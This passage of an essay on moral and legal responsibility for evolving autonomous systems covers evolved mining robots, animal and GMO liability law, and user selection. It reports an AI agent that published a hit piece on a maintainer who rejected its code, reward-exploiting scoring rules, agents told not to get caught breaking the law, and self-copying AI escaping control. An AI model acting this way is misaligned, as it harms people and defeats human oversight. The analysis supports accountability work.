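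The drunk driver is also an imperfect model because the person who drinks is the person who crashes, whereas the laboratory and the robot are separate. In a thesis on autonomous systems, Porter proposes a special tracing principle to connect a human principal with a machine acting as a proxy. Tiffany's view of drunkenness in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (2025) seems to fit evolution without a special principle. On this view, a person can be culpable for a later event because his earlier act caused harm, without any culpability passing from one time to another. So the robot need not have done anything blameworthy. We only have to ask whether the laboratory did something wrong that led to the injury.

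### Human decisions and the start button

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that Matthias writes as if programming must lead step by step to machines that no one controls. She replies that engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence what gets built, and that they could favour machines people can understand. She adds that a society can allow an uncontrollable machine into use and still insist that someone answer for it. On her view, accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Because people set the terms of that relationship, she argues, a responsibility gap will appear only if they choose to have one.

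This is a good reply to anyone who says that evolution makes human accountability impossible. A regulator could require designers of evolutionary processes to explain every injury their products cause. But Matthias was asking who is justly responsible, and such a rule could be unjust. Johnson cites critics who reject Matthias's control requirement, and gives strict liability as an obvious example of responsibility without control. But strict liability doesn't help much with blame because it doesn't depend on fault. She also cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who say that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products. This duty is more useful here because breaking it is a fault. If competent designers check a fitness function for harmful shortcuts, a laboratory that didn't check is at fault even though it could not control what evolved.

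*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) tries to find enough control for responsibility in the single act of starting a machine. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that runs when someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that differs from the blueprint. He grants that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible. But he denies that the robots acted as agents, because they can neither start by themselves nor refuse to start. Pressing the button was the last human decision that contributed to the outcome. He applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off, and could foresee that it might make errors.

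Pressing a button can't be enough for blame. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* gives the example of a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit but is clearly not responsible for it. Calderonio would presumably answer that the guest had no reason to expect trouble and the commander did. But "it might make errors" is nearly as vague as "something will go wrong". To be blamed, the commander needs to know something about what kind of errors to expect and how often.

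Another problem with using this argument against designers is that the mining company pressed the button, while the laboratory wrote the process and handed it over. It is also unclear what counts as pressing the button in an evolving system, because the station builds and activates 140 robots a week without anyone's help. Perhaps one press in week 1 makes someone responsible for all 5,600 robots. It is more plausible that the company makes a new decision each week that it could stop the station and doesn't, but then the argument is about operators.

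### After forty generations

Eiben and colleagues left open how far designers are responsible for effects several generations later. That responsibility might fade, as a parent's does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this comparison for autonomous weapons, saying that holding programmers responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left home. Calderonio objects that AI systems never leave home, since they always depend on human input. A simpler objection is that a parent's responsibility fades largely because a grown child can answer for her own actions, which none of the robots in generation 40 can do.

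Whether the designers' influence fades depends on which of their choices we look at. Suppose each feature of a genotype has a 2 percent chance of changing whenever a robot reproduces. A given feature of a founding robot then has about a 45 percent chance (0.98^39) of reaching week 40 unchanged, and after 200 rounds of reproduction the chance is below 2 percent. If an accident results from an oddity in the first robots' design, it therefore matters a great deal how many generations have passed. The scoring rule, however, acts on every generation. It rewards scrap in week 40 exactly as it did in week 1, and the effects accumulate. The laboratory's connection to a harm that the rule encouraged need not weaken unless someone else rewrites the rule.

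The laboratory does become less able to notice what the robots are doing, since it may not have seen one for months, whereas the company had them in front of it every week. The company's failure to look is a reason to blame the company, but it doesn't automatically reduce the blame on the laboratory. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same outcome, as when each leaves a gate open and a bull gets out.

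Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), defends Matthias by denying any such connection between makers and a truly autonomous robot. Even a company run by saints, he says, would have no say in what the robot does after release, so any pressure on the company has to come beforehand. But he means autonomy in a strict sense close to free will, and he accepts that no such robots exist yet. He does not count a robot as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did. By that standard, the mine's robots are not autonomous, because the laboratory's scoring rule influenced every generation of them, so his argument would not excuse the laboratory.

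### Careful designers and lucky ones

Suppose the laboratory did everything one could reasonably ask. It ran many simulated mines, looked for harmful ways of earning points, fixed those it found, and paid outsiders to look for more. Matthias describes a similar case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmer made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Champagne quotes a comparable example from Huzeyfe Demirtas, in which a soldier takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow and someone dies anyway.

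Defenders of blaming designers should concede that a careful designer who takes a justified risk is not to blame when it goes wrong. But a laboratory doesn't get to decide for itself what counts as careful. A competent designer should check for the known ways in which evolution exploits a scoring rule, and the list gets longer as researchers publish more of them. Being careful also includes considering whether to go ahead, because a system can be too dangerous to release even after a laboratory has taken every available precaution.

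Luck complicates this further. Suppose ten laboratories set up the same process with the same care, and in each, one robot develops the sharp edge in week 1. The edge has a 31 percent chance of lasting, as calculated earlier, so in about seven laboratories it soon disappears and that line of robots never cuts a cable. It seems unfair to blame the designers in the other three more, since all the designers did the same thing.

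Philosophers call this moral luck. If blame depends on the risk that people impose, all ten laboratories deserve the same blame, which is none if they were careful and a good deal if they were careless. The careless case is uncomfortable because a laboratory that has had no accident is as blameworthy as one that has, but nobody is probably investigating it.

Still, the accident seems to change what the laboratories owe. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We wouldn't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he drove on without a word to the parents. To explain this case, Kiener (2025) defends "strict moral answerability", roughly the view that a person can owe others an explanation for harm even if he was not at fault. On this view, the three unlucky laboratories owe the injured workers an account of what happened, and perhaps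 an apology and some changes to the process. The other seven have no injury to explain, though all ten could still deserve equal blame.

### Many hands

The discussion so far has treated the laboratory as one person. Goetze points out in *Mind the Gap* that large, complex teams design autonomous systems, which dilutes each member's agency. Outside suppliers make responsibility even harder to assign. The laboratory might have taken its mutation operators from a public library, its motors from a manufacturer and its simulator from a university. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved agents around language models that its designers had not trained.

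Johnson answers that each party is accountable for its own contribution. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them. This works less well for an evolved robot because no one wrote a specification for the sharp edge. Each contribution can also be harmless on its own. A printer that can make sharp edges poses little danger if robots earn no points for sharp edges, and awarding points for scrap metal is safer if no robot can cut. The printer's manufacturer and whoever wrote the scoring rule could each truthfully say their part was safe.

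Somebody therefore has to answer for the combination, and the obvious candidate is the laboratory, which put the pieces together and was the only party able to test them as a whole. Others may be responsible too. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. Within the laboratory, the person who wrote the scoring rule may have been following a manager's instructions, so dividing the blame would require knowing who could have objected and who had been told to keep the robots supplied with metal.

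### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers would avoid these difficulties by having someone volunteer to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, grant that neither a truly autonomous robot nor its programmer is a suitable target of blame. They propose that a person of high standing, such as a general or a president, should sign a "blank check" before anyone deploys the robots, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. If no one is willing to sign, they say, the robots should not be deployed. A ship's captain already accepts a similar arrangement. She takes the blame for what her officers do, even where no clear causal chain leads back to her, in return for the prestige of being captain.

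The director of the laboratory could also accept responsibility in this way. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) see a similar approach in the pledges of some self-driving car manufacturers to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause.

The main objection is that accepting blame can't make a person blameworthy. If the director was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she was careful and the risk was justified, she did nothing wrong, even if she signed. Similarly, signing a statement that others may call her a liar wouldn't make her one. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this objection and reply that a link of responsibility doesn't have to be causal, because people can create it by agreement, as they create the link between a word and a thing. People do create obligations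 this way when they make promises, but it is much less plausible that they can create guilt by agreement.

The objection seems right, but it leaves much of the proposal intact. The director can still commit to explaining any accident, paying for it, and stopping the process if a second one happens. Champagne and Tonkens also expect someone who will face punishment to work hard beforehand to make the robots safe. If the director accepts that task and then neglects it, she deserves blame for the neglect. So a signature can lead to blame indirectly, by giving someone a duty that she may fail to carry out.

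Champagne and Tonkens require the person who signs to have high standing and to give informed, unforced consent, because a laboratory might otherwise pick a junior engineer who is in no position to refuse. They also consider the cynical objection that a new volunteer will come forward after every disaster, and reply that people learn from disasters and will become less willing to sign. This is probably true if earlier signatories actually suffered consequences. But the director's signature doesn't make the risk acceptable to the miners, who haven't signed anything.

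### The laboratory's share

The laboratory's scoring rule awarded points for metal whether it was scrap or still in use. An engineer who spent an afternoon considering what else would earn points would probably have thought of cables. There were simple remedies, such as deducting more points for damaged equipment than a robot could earn from the metal.

If nobody at the laboratory asked, the laboratory is to blame for exposing the workers to this risk, and would be equally to blame if the sharp edge had died out in week 2. It is not to blame for failing to predict the edge itself. Because a worker was injured, it also owes that worker an explanation, and would owe one even if it had been careful.

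If the laboratory did ask, tested the remedies in simulation and found no damaged cables, it deserves little or no blame, provided that the remaining risk was worth taking and that it told the company what it had not been able to rule out. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for failing to warn. A useful warning would say that the robots earn points for metal, that they might start taking it from equipment, and that someone should compare their grippers every month with those from the first week. A sentence in the manual saying that robots may behave unexpectedly would not be enough, because the company couldn't act on it. A company that ignored the specific warning would have a much weaker excuse than the laboratory.

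## Should the operators answer?

The mining company could have stopped its station in any of the forty weeks before the accident. It also had milder options, such as building fewer robots, holding a new batch back for inspection, or keeping robots out of tunnels where people were working. The laboratory had none of these options once it handed over the process. Calderonio's argument about the start button therefore applies better to the company than to the laboratory.

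The company also profits from the robots and sees them every day. Profit is a reason to make the company pay, because a firm that keeps the gains from a risky process shouldn't leave injured workers with the losses. But careful companies make profits too, so profiting doesn't make the company blameworthy. Seeing the robots every day is relevant to blame, because it gives the company a chance to know what is happening while it can still act.

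The operator could have known about the sharp edge quite early. Suppose an inspector had picked ten of the 140 robots at random every week and compared their grippers with photographs of the original design. If the edge spread at the rate worked out earlier, she would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding it by week 11, 29 weeks before the accident. This would have taken perhaps two hours a week. It is much less certain that she would have realised the edge mattered.

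### What the manual hands over

The operator normally answers for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the maker for one that doesn't, as in Matthias's example of the candle. This is fair to the operator because she can use the manual to decide whether the machine suits the job and to train her staff. But this depends on the machine continuing to work as described, apart from wear, which the maintenance schedule is supposed to deal with.

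Most robots in use still fit this pattern. Nguyen and colleagues note that makers of humanoid robots typically train the control software in advance and freeze it on deployment. For robots that keep changing, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop, in which the robot acts and its design stays fixed, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which the design changes. A manual for such a robot can be accurate only until the slow loop next changes the design. At the mine, the slow loop takes a week, and by week 40 nine in ten robots had a gripper that the original manual did not describe.

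The old test then gives odd results. If the maker answers for every departure from the manual, the laboratory answers for nearly everything, including changes it never had a chance to see. A maker can try to avoid this by making the customer responsible for everything. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the current terms of one of the biggest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause may settle which of the two firms ultimately pays. But the customer still lacks any knowledge the provider kept to itself, and an injured miner never agreed to the clause.

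A better manual would describe the process instead of the product. It could list what earns points, which parts the printer can't make, how many generations the laboratory has tried in simulation, and what to inspect each week. This information would stay accurate until someone changed the process. The company would have to supply an up-to-date description of the robots it actually has. This seems fair because the company's own station built them, so for the robots of week 40 the company is closer to a manufacturer than a customer.

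### Wild and domestic

Farmers and zoos have long kept animals, which act on their own, vary and reproduce, and the law has had to decide who pays when one hurts somebody. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper liable, usually the person who owns or possesses the animal. If the animal belongs to a dangerous species, the keeper is liable however careful he was. A species is dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe.

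For a dog or a horse, the injured person has to prove more. The harm must have been likely, or likely to be severe, because of a characteristic that such animals don't normally have or have only in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about that characteristic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of their field and caused a crash on a main road. The owners had not been careless about the fence, but the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses bolt when frightened and the owners knew this.

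German civil law makes pet owners liable without fault for harm their animals cause, but people who keep domestic animals for their work can escape liability. A farmer whose cow injures someone is not liable if he proves that he supervised it with due care, or that the injury would have happened even with due care. A mining company would like to have the same defence.

It is hard to say which kind of animal the robots resemble. The English distinction works because a species has a fairly settled character, so next year's spaniels will behave much like this year's. A robot population that starts out like spaniels but changes every week has no settled character, and the company can't point to centuries of people living safely alongside it. Applying the English rule for domestic animals would also reward a company for not inspecting its robots, because it then wouldn't know what is unusual about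 them. For compensation, the rule for dangerous species fits better, at least where the robots are strong enough to injure someone badly. The German rule for working animals would be a defensible compromise, because it requires the keeper, who has the records, to prove that he took care.

The Animals Act also sensibly provides that someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one, so an owner can't end his liability by leaving a gate open. Under a similar rule, the company would remain the keeper of a robot that wandered out of the mine. But the rule applies to an animal that somebody once kept, and it does not clearly cover young born in the wild after the escape. This hardly matters for most animals, but if a machine can reproduce outside its owner's premises, the later generations may do most of the damage. A program that copies itself onto other computers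 raises a further problem, because the original may still be where it should be.

Animal law is also a poor guide to how much blame remains with the designer. It usually holds the keeper responsible without considering the breeder's role. The laboratory shouldn't be excused in the same way, because it wrote a scoring rule that goes on selecting among the system's descendants after the sale, and a dog breeder does not.

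### Modified organisms and their descendants

The law on genetically modified organisms deals with descendants directly. The German Genetic Engineering Act, which the justice ministry publishes as *Gesetz zur Regelung der Gentechnik* (1990), treats the offspring of a modified organism as modified too, as long as they carry traits that go back to the engineering. If such a trait kills or injures someone or damages property, the operator has to pay, and the victim doesn't need to show any fault. The number of generations in between makes no difference. (The details here follow the Act as it stood in 2016.)

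The Act also addresses how hard it is for a victim to prove what happened in someone else's laboratory. If a modified organism caused the damage, courts presume that its engineered traits were the cause. The operator can rebut this by showing that other traits probably were. If the facts suggest a link to an operator's work, the victim can demand information about it, unless that information must be kept secret. When several operators are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the operators divide the cost mainly according to how much each contributed to the damage. The Act caps liability at 85 million euros, so if the claims from one event come to 170 million, each victim gets half of what they are owed.

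Operators also have duties before anything goes wrong. They must assess the risks beforehand, review the assessment regularly, revise it at once if their safety measures are no longer adequate, and keep records. Under such rules, a mining company would have to keep reviewing its safety assessment from week 1.

Two features of the Act would cause trouble if a legislature copied it for evolving machines. The first is its focus on engineered traits. Mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of random mutations, doesn't count as genetic engineering unless the organisms involved are already modified. A trait that appears by chance in a descendant may therefore be one of the "other traits" that let the operator escape liability. Separating what engineers inserted from what the organism would have had anyway makes sense for a genetically modified plant, but not for the robots in the mine, because random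 change is how the process was meant to produce them. A company could argue that nobody engineered the sharp edge and win, even though traits nobody engineered are what made the robots risky. A law for evolving machines would have to cover every inherited trait, however it arose.

The second is the Act's treatment of approval. Once the authorities have approved an organism for the market, other liability law replaces the strict regime, although the approved manufacturer can't argue in its defence that science could not yet have detected a defect caused by the engineering. If the approval covers descendants, only its holder counts as the operator, so a farmer who grows the approved seed does not become one. This is reasonable if next year's maize is much like the maize the authorities examined. We would learn little about the robots of week 40 from an approval of those of week 1, and the holder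 might be a laboratory that had not seen the robots since then.

The word "operator" covers more people in this area than in the mine. The German definition includes anyone who carries out genetic engineering in his own name or first puts the product on the market, so it covers people we would call designers. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, an international agreement adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, goes further and defines an operator as "any person in direct or indirect control" of a living modified organism. Depending on national law, this could include the developer, producer, permit holder, importer or carrier, among others. If damage occurs, the operator must inform the authorities, evaluate the damage and take measures to contain or repair it. If the operator fails to act, the authorities can do so and recover the costs.

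The Protocol defines damage as harm to biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account, so it isn't a ready-made scheme for compensating an injured miner. Its definition of an operator is still useful because it depends on who had control rather than on job titles. But its list of possible operators is long enough to include everybody, so it doesn't establish who has to check the grippers. National laws have to assign that duty, and so would the contract between the laboratory and the company.

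### Seeing without understanding

Defenders of the company will say that it digs for ore and knows nothing about artificial evolution. An employee might see a slightly sharper gripper every day without noticing anything wrong. Even specialists such as Eiben and colleagues admit that they don't yet understand the process well enough.

This is a partial excuse at best. A company that knows it can't judge the robots can hire someone who can, run them only where nobody works, or decline to run them. Taking on a dangerous job without the competence to do it is a familiar kind of fault. The company also knows things the laboratory doesn't, such as which cables are live, how much scrap lies in the tunnels, and what metal arrives at the station. If the mine had hardly any loose copper and the robots began delivering plenty of it, a storekeeper with no training in computer science could have asked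 where it came from.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

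One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply. They made mistakes, and investigators could describe the accident as human error, but someone else had designed the panel that misled them.

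A worker at the mine who watches the scores on a screen is in a similar position. The screen shows the robots collecting more metal every week, which looks like good news. She may see even less as inspection becomes more automated. Nguyen and colleagues find that checking changes to robots is gradually moving from human supervisors to world models, which are learned simulators that predict what a changed robot will do. If the simulator doesn't represent the gripper properly, her screen will show a pass.

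Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame this worker. It is a much weaker reason not to blame the company, which chose the screen, decided how many people would watch it and could have paid for a better one. Within the company, the people to blame are those who had the information, time and authority to act, and who would not have lost their jobs for stopping production. If nobody met this description, whoever arranged things that way is to blame.

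A company can also be a crumple zone. A small firm that rents an evolutionary process from a very large one may be unable to inspect the process's inner workings or negotiate the contract. If that contract makes the small firm solely responsible, it may be taking the blame for something that only the provider could have fixed. Blame should depend on what each firm could see and change, and sometimes both are responsible.

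### The agent that wrote about a maintainer

A case from February 2026 tests these arguments on a real operator. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing graphs, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The rejection was routine, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then published a long post attacking Shambaugh's character.

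The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave agents working on the internet with little supervision. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the person running it came forward anonymously later that month and described it as a social experiment. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent passed on a comment from another developer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, and the agent stayed online for days.

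The agent's instructions were in a text file that also served as its memory between sessions. One line read "Don't stand down", and the last line invited the agent to update the file as it learned. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* traces this invitation to OpenClaw's standard template and notes that either the operator or the agent can rewrite the file. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down", or another line about championing free speech, was added or changed. This was evolution only in a loose sense, as with the single agents that Shao and colleagues tested. But later sessions inherited what earlier ones had written, and the operator apparently had no record of who had written what.

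No one can verify the statement because its author is anonymous. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence, from an activity log on The Shamblog, is that the post appeared 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. A program was therefore probably running the account, but the operator could still have sent instructions during those hours.

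The operator is to blame on any of these accounts, most obviously if they directed the attack or wrote it. If the operator wrote the combative instructions and the agent did the rest, the operator was careless to give such an agent a public blog and tell it not to ask questions. If the agent added the worst lines itself, the operator had still left the file open to changes and not kept track of them. "I don't know how that line got there" is a weak excuse from the one person who could have checked. The operator could fairly reply that nobody had heard of an agent doing this before, and perhaps a researched attack on a named person was hard to foresee, but the operator could have foreseen an insulting post about somebody.

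The operator could have required approval before anything went online, taken away access to the blog, or switched the agent off. A comment later posted from the agent's account left out these options when it defended the operator on the grounds that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a line to the instructions. Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and the account soon became inactive.

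Other parties contributed too, since OpenClaw supplied the template and several companies supplied the language models. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a warning from legal and technology experts that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. Here, though, the operator rotated between providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, so it is fair to ask the operator to answer for what the agent did.

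### When the operator can't pay

Shambaugh calls for rules that would make operators liable and let people trace agents back to them. Liability is of little use without tracing, since a victim can't sue an operator she can't find, and even an operator she finds may not have the money to pay damages.

A firm's limited assets affect safety as well as compensation. Suppose a firm could spend 50,000 euros a year on inspections that would prevent a 1 percent annual chance of a 10 million euro accident. The inspections avoid an expected loss of 100,000 euros a year, so they are worth buying. But if the firm owns only 2 million euros, it can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is 20,000 euros a year. If it considers only money, it will skip the inspections and risk bankruptcy.

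Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. The German Act requires the federal government to make insurance or a comparable guarantee compulsory for anyone who releases modified organisms or runs the riskier kinds of facility. Keith's panel discussed a scheme for catastrophic AI risks that would borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, the operator of each large reactor buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund. If an insurer charged our small firm 100,000 euros a year without inspections and very little with them, the firm would have a reason to inspect.

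Insurers need to estimate the risk, however, and for an evolving population last year's accident rate may be a poor predictor of this year's. They would probably have to require regular inspections and adjust the premium as the robots changed. If no insurer will cover a process at a price the operator can afford, that is some evidence that the operator shouldn't be running it. Another remedy is to let victims claim from the designer too, as they can from several operators under the German Act. A laboratory that might have to pay for its customers' accidents will be more careful about who it supplies the process to.

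### The company's forty weeks

The mining company should pay the injured worker whether or not it was careful. It ran the station, took the profits and brought machines of unknown character into the tunnels where he worked. He did not accept this risk merely by turning up for work. Similarly, under the Animals Act, an employee who works with animals doesn't count as having voluntarily accepted the risks that come with the job.

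The company's blame depends on what it did during the forty weeks. If the laboratory had warned it about metal from equipment and recommended checking the grippers monthly, and nobody did, the company is seriously at fault. Someone spending two hours a week on checks would very likely have found the edge months earlier, and would have known why it mattered if they had read the warning.

If nobody warned the company, it has a better excuse for not recognising a dangerous gripper, but not for failing to ask where the metal came from, because it knew what was in its own tunnels. It also knew that the robots changed every week, which is enough to make a safety assessment from week 1 out of date. The managers who decided how to monitor the station are to blame, not a worker who could see only the scores.

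If the company did inspect the robots, found the edge and asked the laboratory about it, and the laboratory mistakenly said it was harmless, then the company acted much as a careful operator should. It would still owe the worker compensation and an explanation. But much of the blame would go back to the laboratory, because the company had asked it a specific question in time to prevent the accident.

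## Should users and everyone else who selects answer?

The crews at the mine wrote no code and never saw the scoring rule, but every robot after week 1 descended from robots they had kept. They chose the robots that made their work easier. When they kept a robot for its metal, the rest of its genotype could also be passed on to the next generation.

Breeders have often selected without intending the result. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals or plants they like best and change the breed without planning to. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that return to the wild, also includes the unintended effects of human propagation among the causes of domestication.

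People who use software can select in the same way. If a developer builds the next version from the agents that customers kept, copied, rated highly or paid for, the customers have chosen its parents. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent's safety collapsed soon after it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund. A real customer who gave that rating would probably have thought she was just saying thank you. But a choice counts as selection only if it affects what comes next, so someone who buys the last robot of a discontinued model isn't selecting.

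### Is anyone steering?

Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may leave people with less control over this process than they seem to have. In his hypothetical scenario, companies give their AI agents different instructions, and one company changes "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options than its rivals' and does better. Other companies copy it, and those that refuse lose business. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour selfish agents, which spread with little regard for people. He says it won't be enough for some developers to build safe systems, because less careful developers will outcompete them.

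Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody chooses the parents. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and they often keep dogs that attack people from reproducing. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people control which of them reproduce. This control doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could breed weapons to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich also accept that competing companies can together produce a result none of them intended. But airlines compete hard too, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards.

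Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, object that this picture assumes central control. Anyone can download, copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. To them, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A firm might breed its model to be docile, but downstream platforms might then favour versions that attract attention or evade filters. They also think the comparison with farm animals is misleading even where people control reproduction. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system escape control.

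Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. He thinks breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait. If an AI system is bred to be addictive, he traces the harm to the human pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes. The two sides also interpret the same experiments differently. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that its designers chose the tests. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds to settle such cases.

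In the summer of 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument and a reply by Müller and colleagues. They say that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could allow uncontrolled evolution. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

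In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such caution ignores the benefits people give up. He also notes that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia, though he admits that doing this with AI carries some risk. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about that policy.

On Boudry's view, many people might answer, because somebody kept every system that survives. But those people may not have wanted the harm. Buyers of pugs wanted dogs with flat faces, and many pugs now have trouble breathing. A tobacco company wants people to keep smoking, so the comparison with cigarettes fits only selectors who know what they are selecting for. Some biologists also question whether domestication is simply a matter of human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition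 for domestication* that domestic species emerged from a wider variety of interactions.

If Müller and colleagues are right, it makes little sense to blame any one user for the direction in which open-weight models evolve. But someone decided to publish the weights, and someone runs the website that distributes the copies. If no one controls a population today because of a choice someone made last year, blame may still trace back to that choice. Publishing weights isn't automatically wrong, since it also lets outsiders study and repair a model. The remedies that Müller and colleagues propose, which The Living Library summarises, include restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Developers, platforms and governments could carry out these remedies, but an ordinary user could not.

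In Hendrycks's scenario, companies may go out of business if they hold back, which is an excuse most users don't have. It is a partial excuse at best, because a company that tells its agent not to get caught knows what it is doing. But a company can't change what the market rewards on its own, so that task falls mainly to governments, or to rivals who agree on a common standard.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

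Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, gives some idea of what thousands of independent breeders do. A developer downloads a model, trains it further and uploads the result as a new model with a link to its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models, and a few of the trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

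Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child. The child had a different licence in 15 percent of cases, or about 48,000. Most of these changes went from restrictive licences to more permissive ones or to "copyleft" ones, which require later versions to stay open. If developers had changed licences at random, we would expect about equal numbers of changes in each direction. When they put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84 percent of the changes followed that order.

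The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, prohibits uses such as making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence. When a modified version had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Some of these changes may violate the Gemma licence, though Laufer and colleagues did not check individual cases. They suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

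The documentation also became thinner. A model card describes what a model does, how well it works and what risks it has. The parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording that indicated automatic generation.

Two children of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that developers working separately tend to make the same changes, which is some evidence against Boudry's expectation that many breeders will pull in different directions. The evidence is limited because Laufer and colleagues compared labels and documents, not the models' behaviour. They also relied on developers to record a model's parent, and changes to the website's forms may explain part of the pattern. They did not test whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants, so the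 trend could come entirely from what developers change when they make a new model, without any selection among the results.

Lost documentation affects blame because it limits what later users can know. If the first model's card includes a warning that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and a developer three generations later omits it, a clinic that uses the fifth generation has a better excuse than the developer. But the clinic is still partly to blame if it chose a model with an almost empty card for medical work.

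### When each choice changes almost nothing

Each of these developers wrote one short card, and probably none of them wanted to strip the warnings from a whole family of models. The crews at the mine are in a similar position. Suppose that ten crews each choose a tenth of the parents, and that about half of the sharp edge's 20 percent advantage comes from the scoring rule and the rest from the crews' liking for metal. In week 40, 126 of the 140 robots had the edge. If one crew had ignored metal from the start, about 121 would have had it, and if all ten crews had, about 32 would.

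Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes Helen Nissenbaum's explanation that "it may not be obvious who is to blame" in such cases, because the most visible causes of a mishap are often separate from the decisions behind it. Better records would help only up to a point. We know exactly what each crew at the mine chose, but it is still unclear what any of them should answer for. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it a "responsibility void" when a group should be accountable for an outcome that none of its members intended.

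At the mine, a crew's own choices made a difference, though the crew might say otherwise. If every robot with the edge is equally likely to cut a cable, having 121 of them instead of 126 lowers the risk in week 40 by about 4 percent, and the crew gives up only some scrap.

In other cases, one party really can't prevent the harm alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) starts from the principle that a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Under this principle, nobody is responsible in three of the four possible combinations of choices, because neither factory can rule out the damage on its own.

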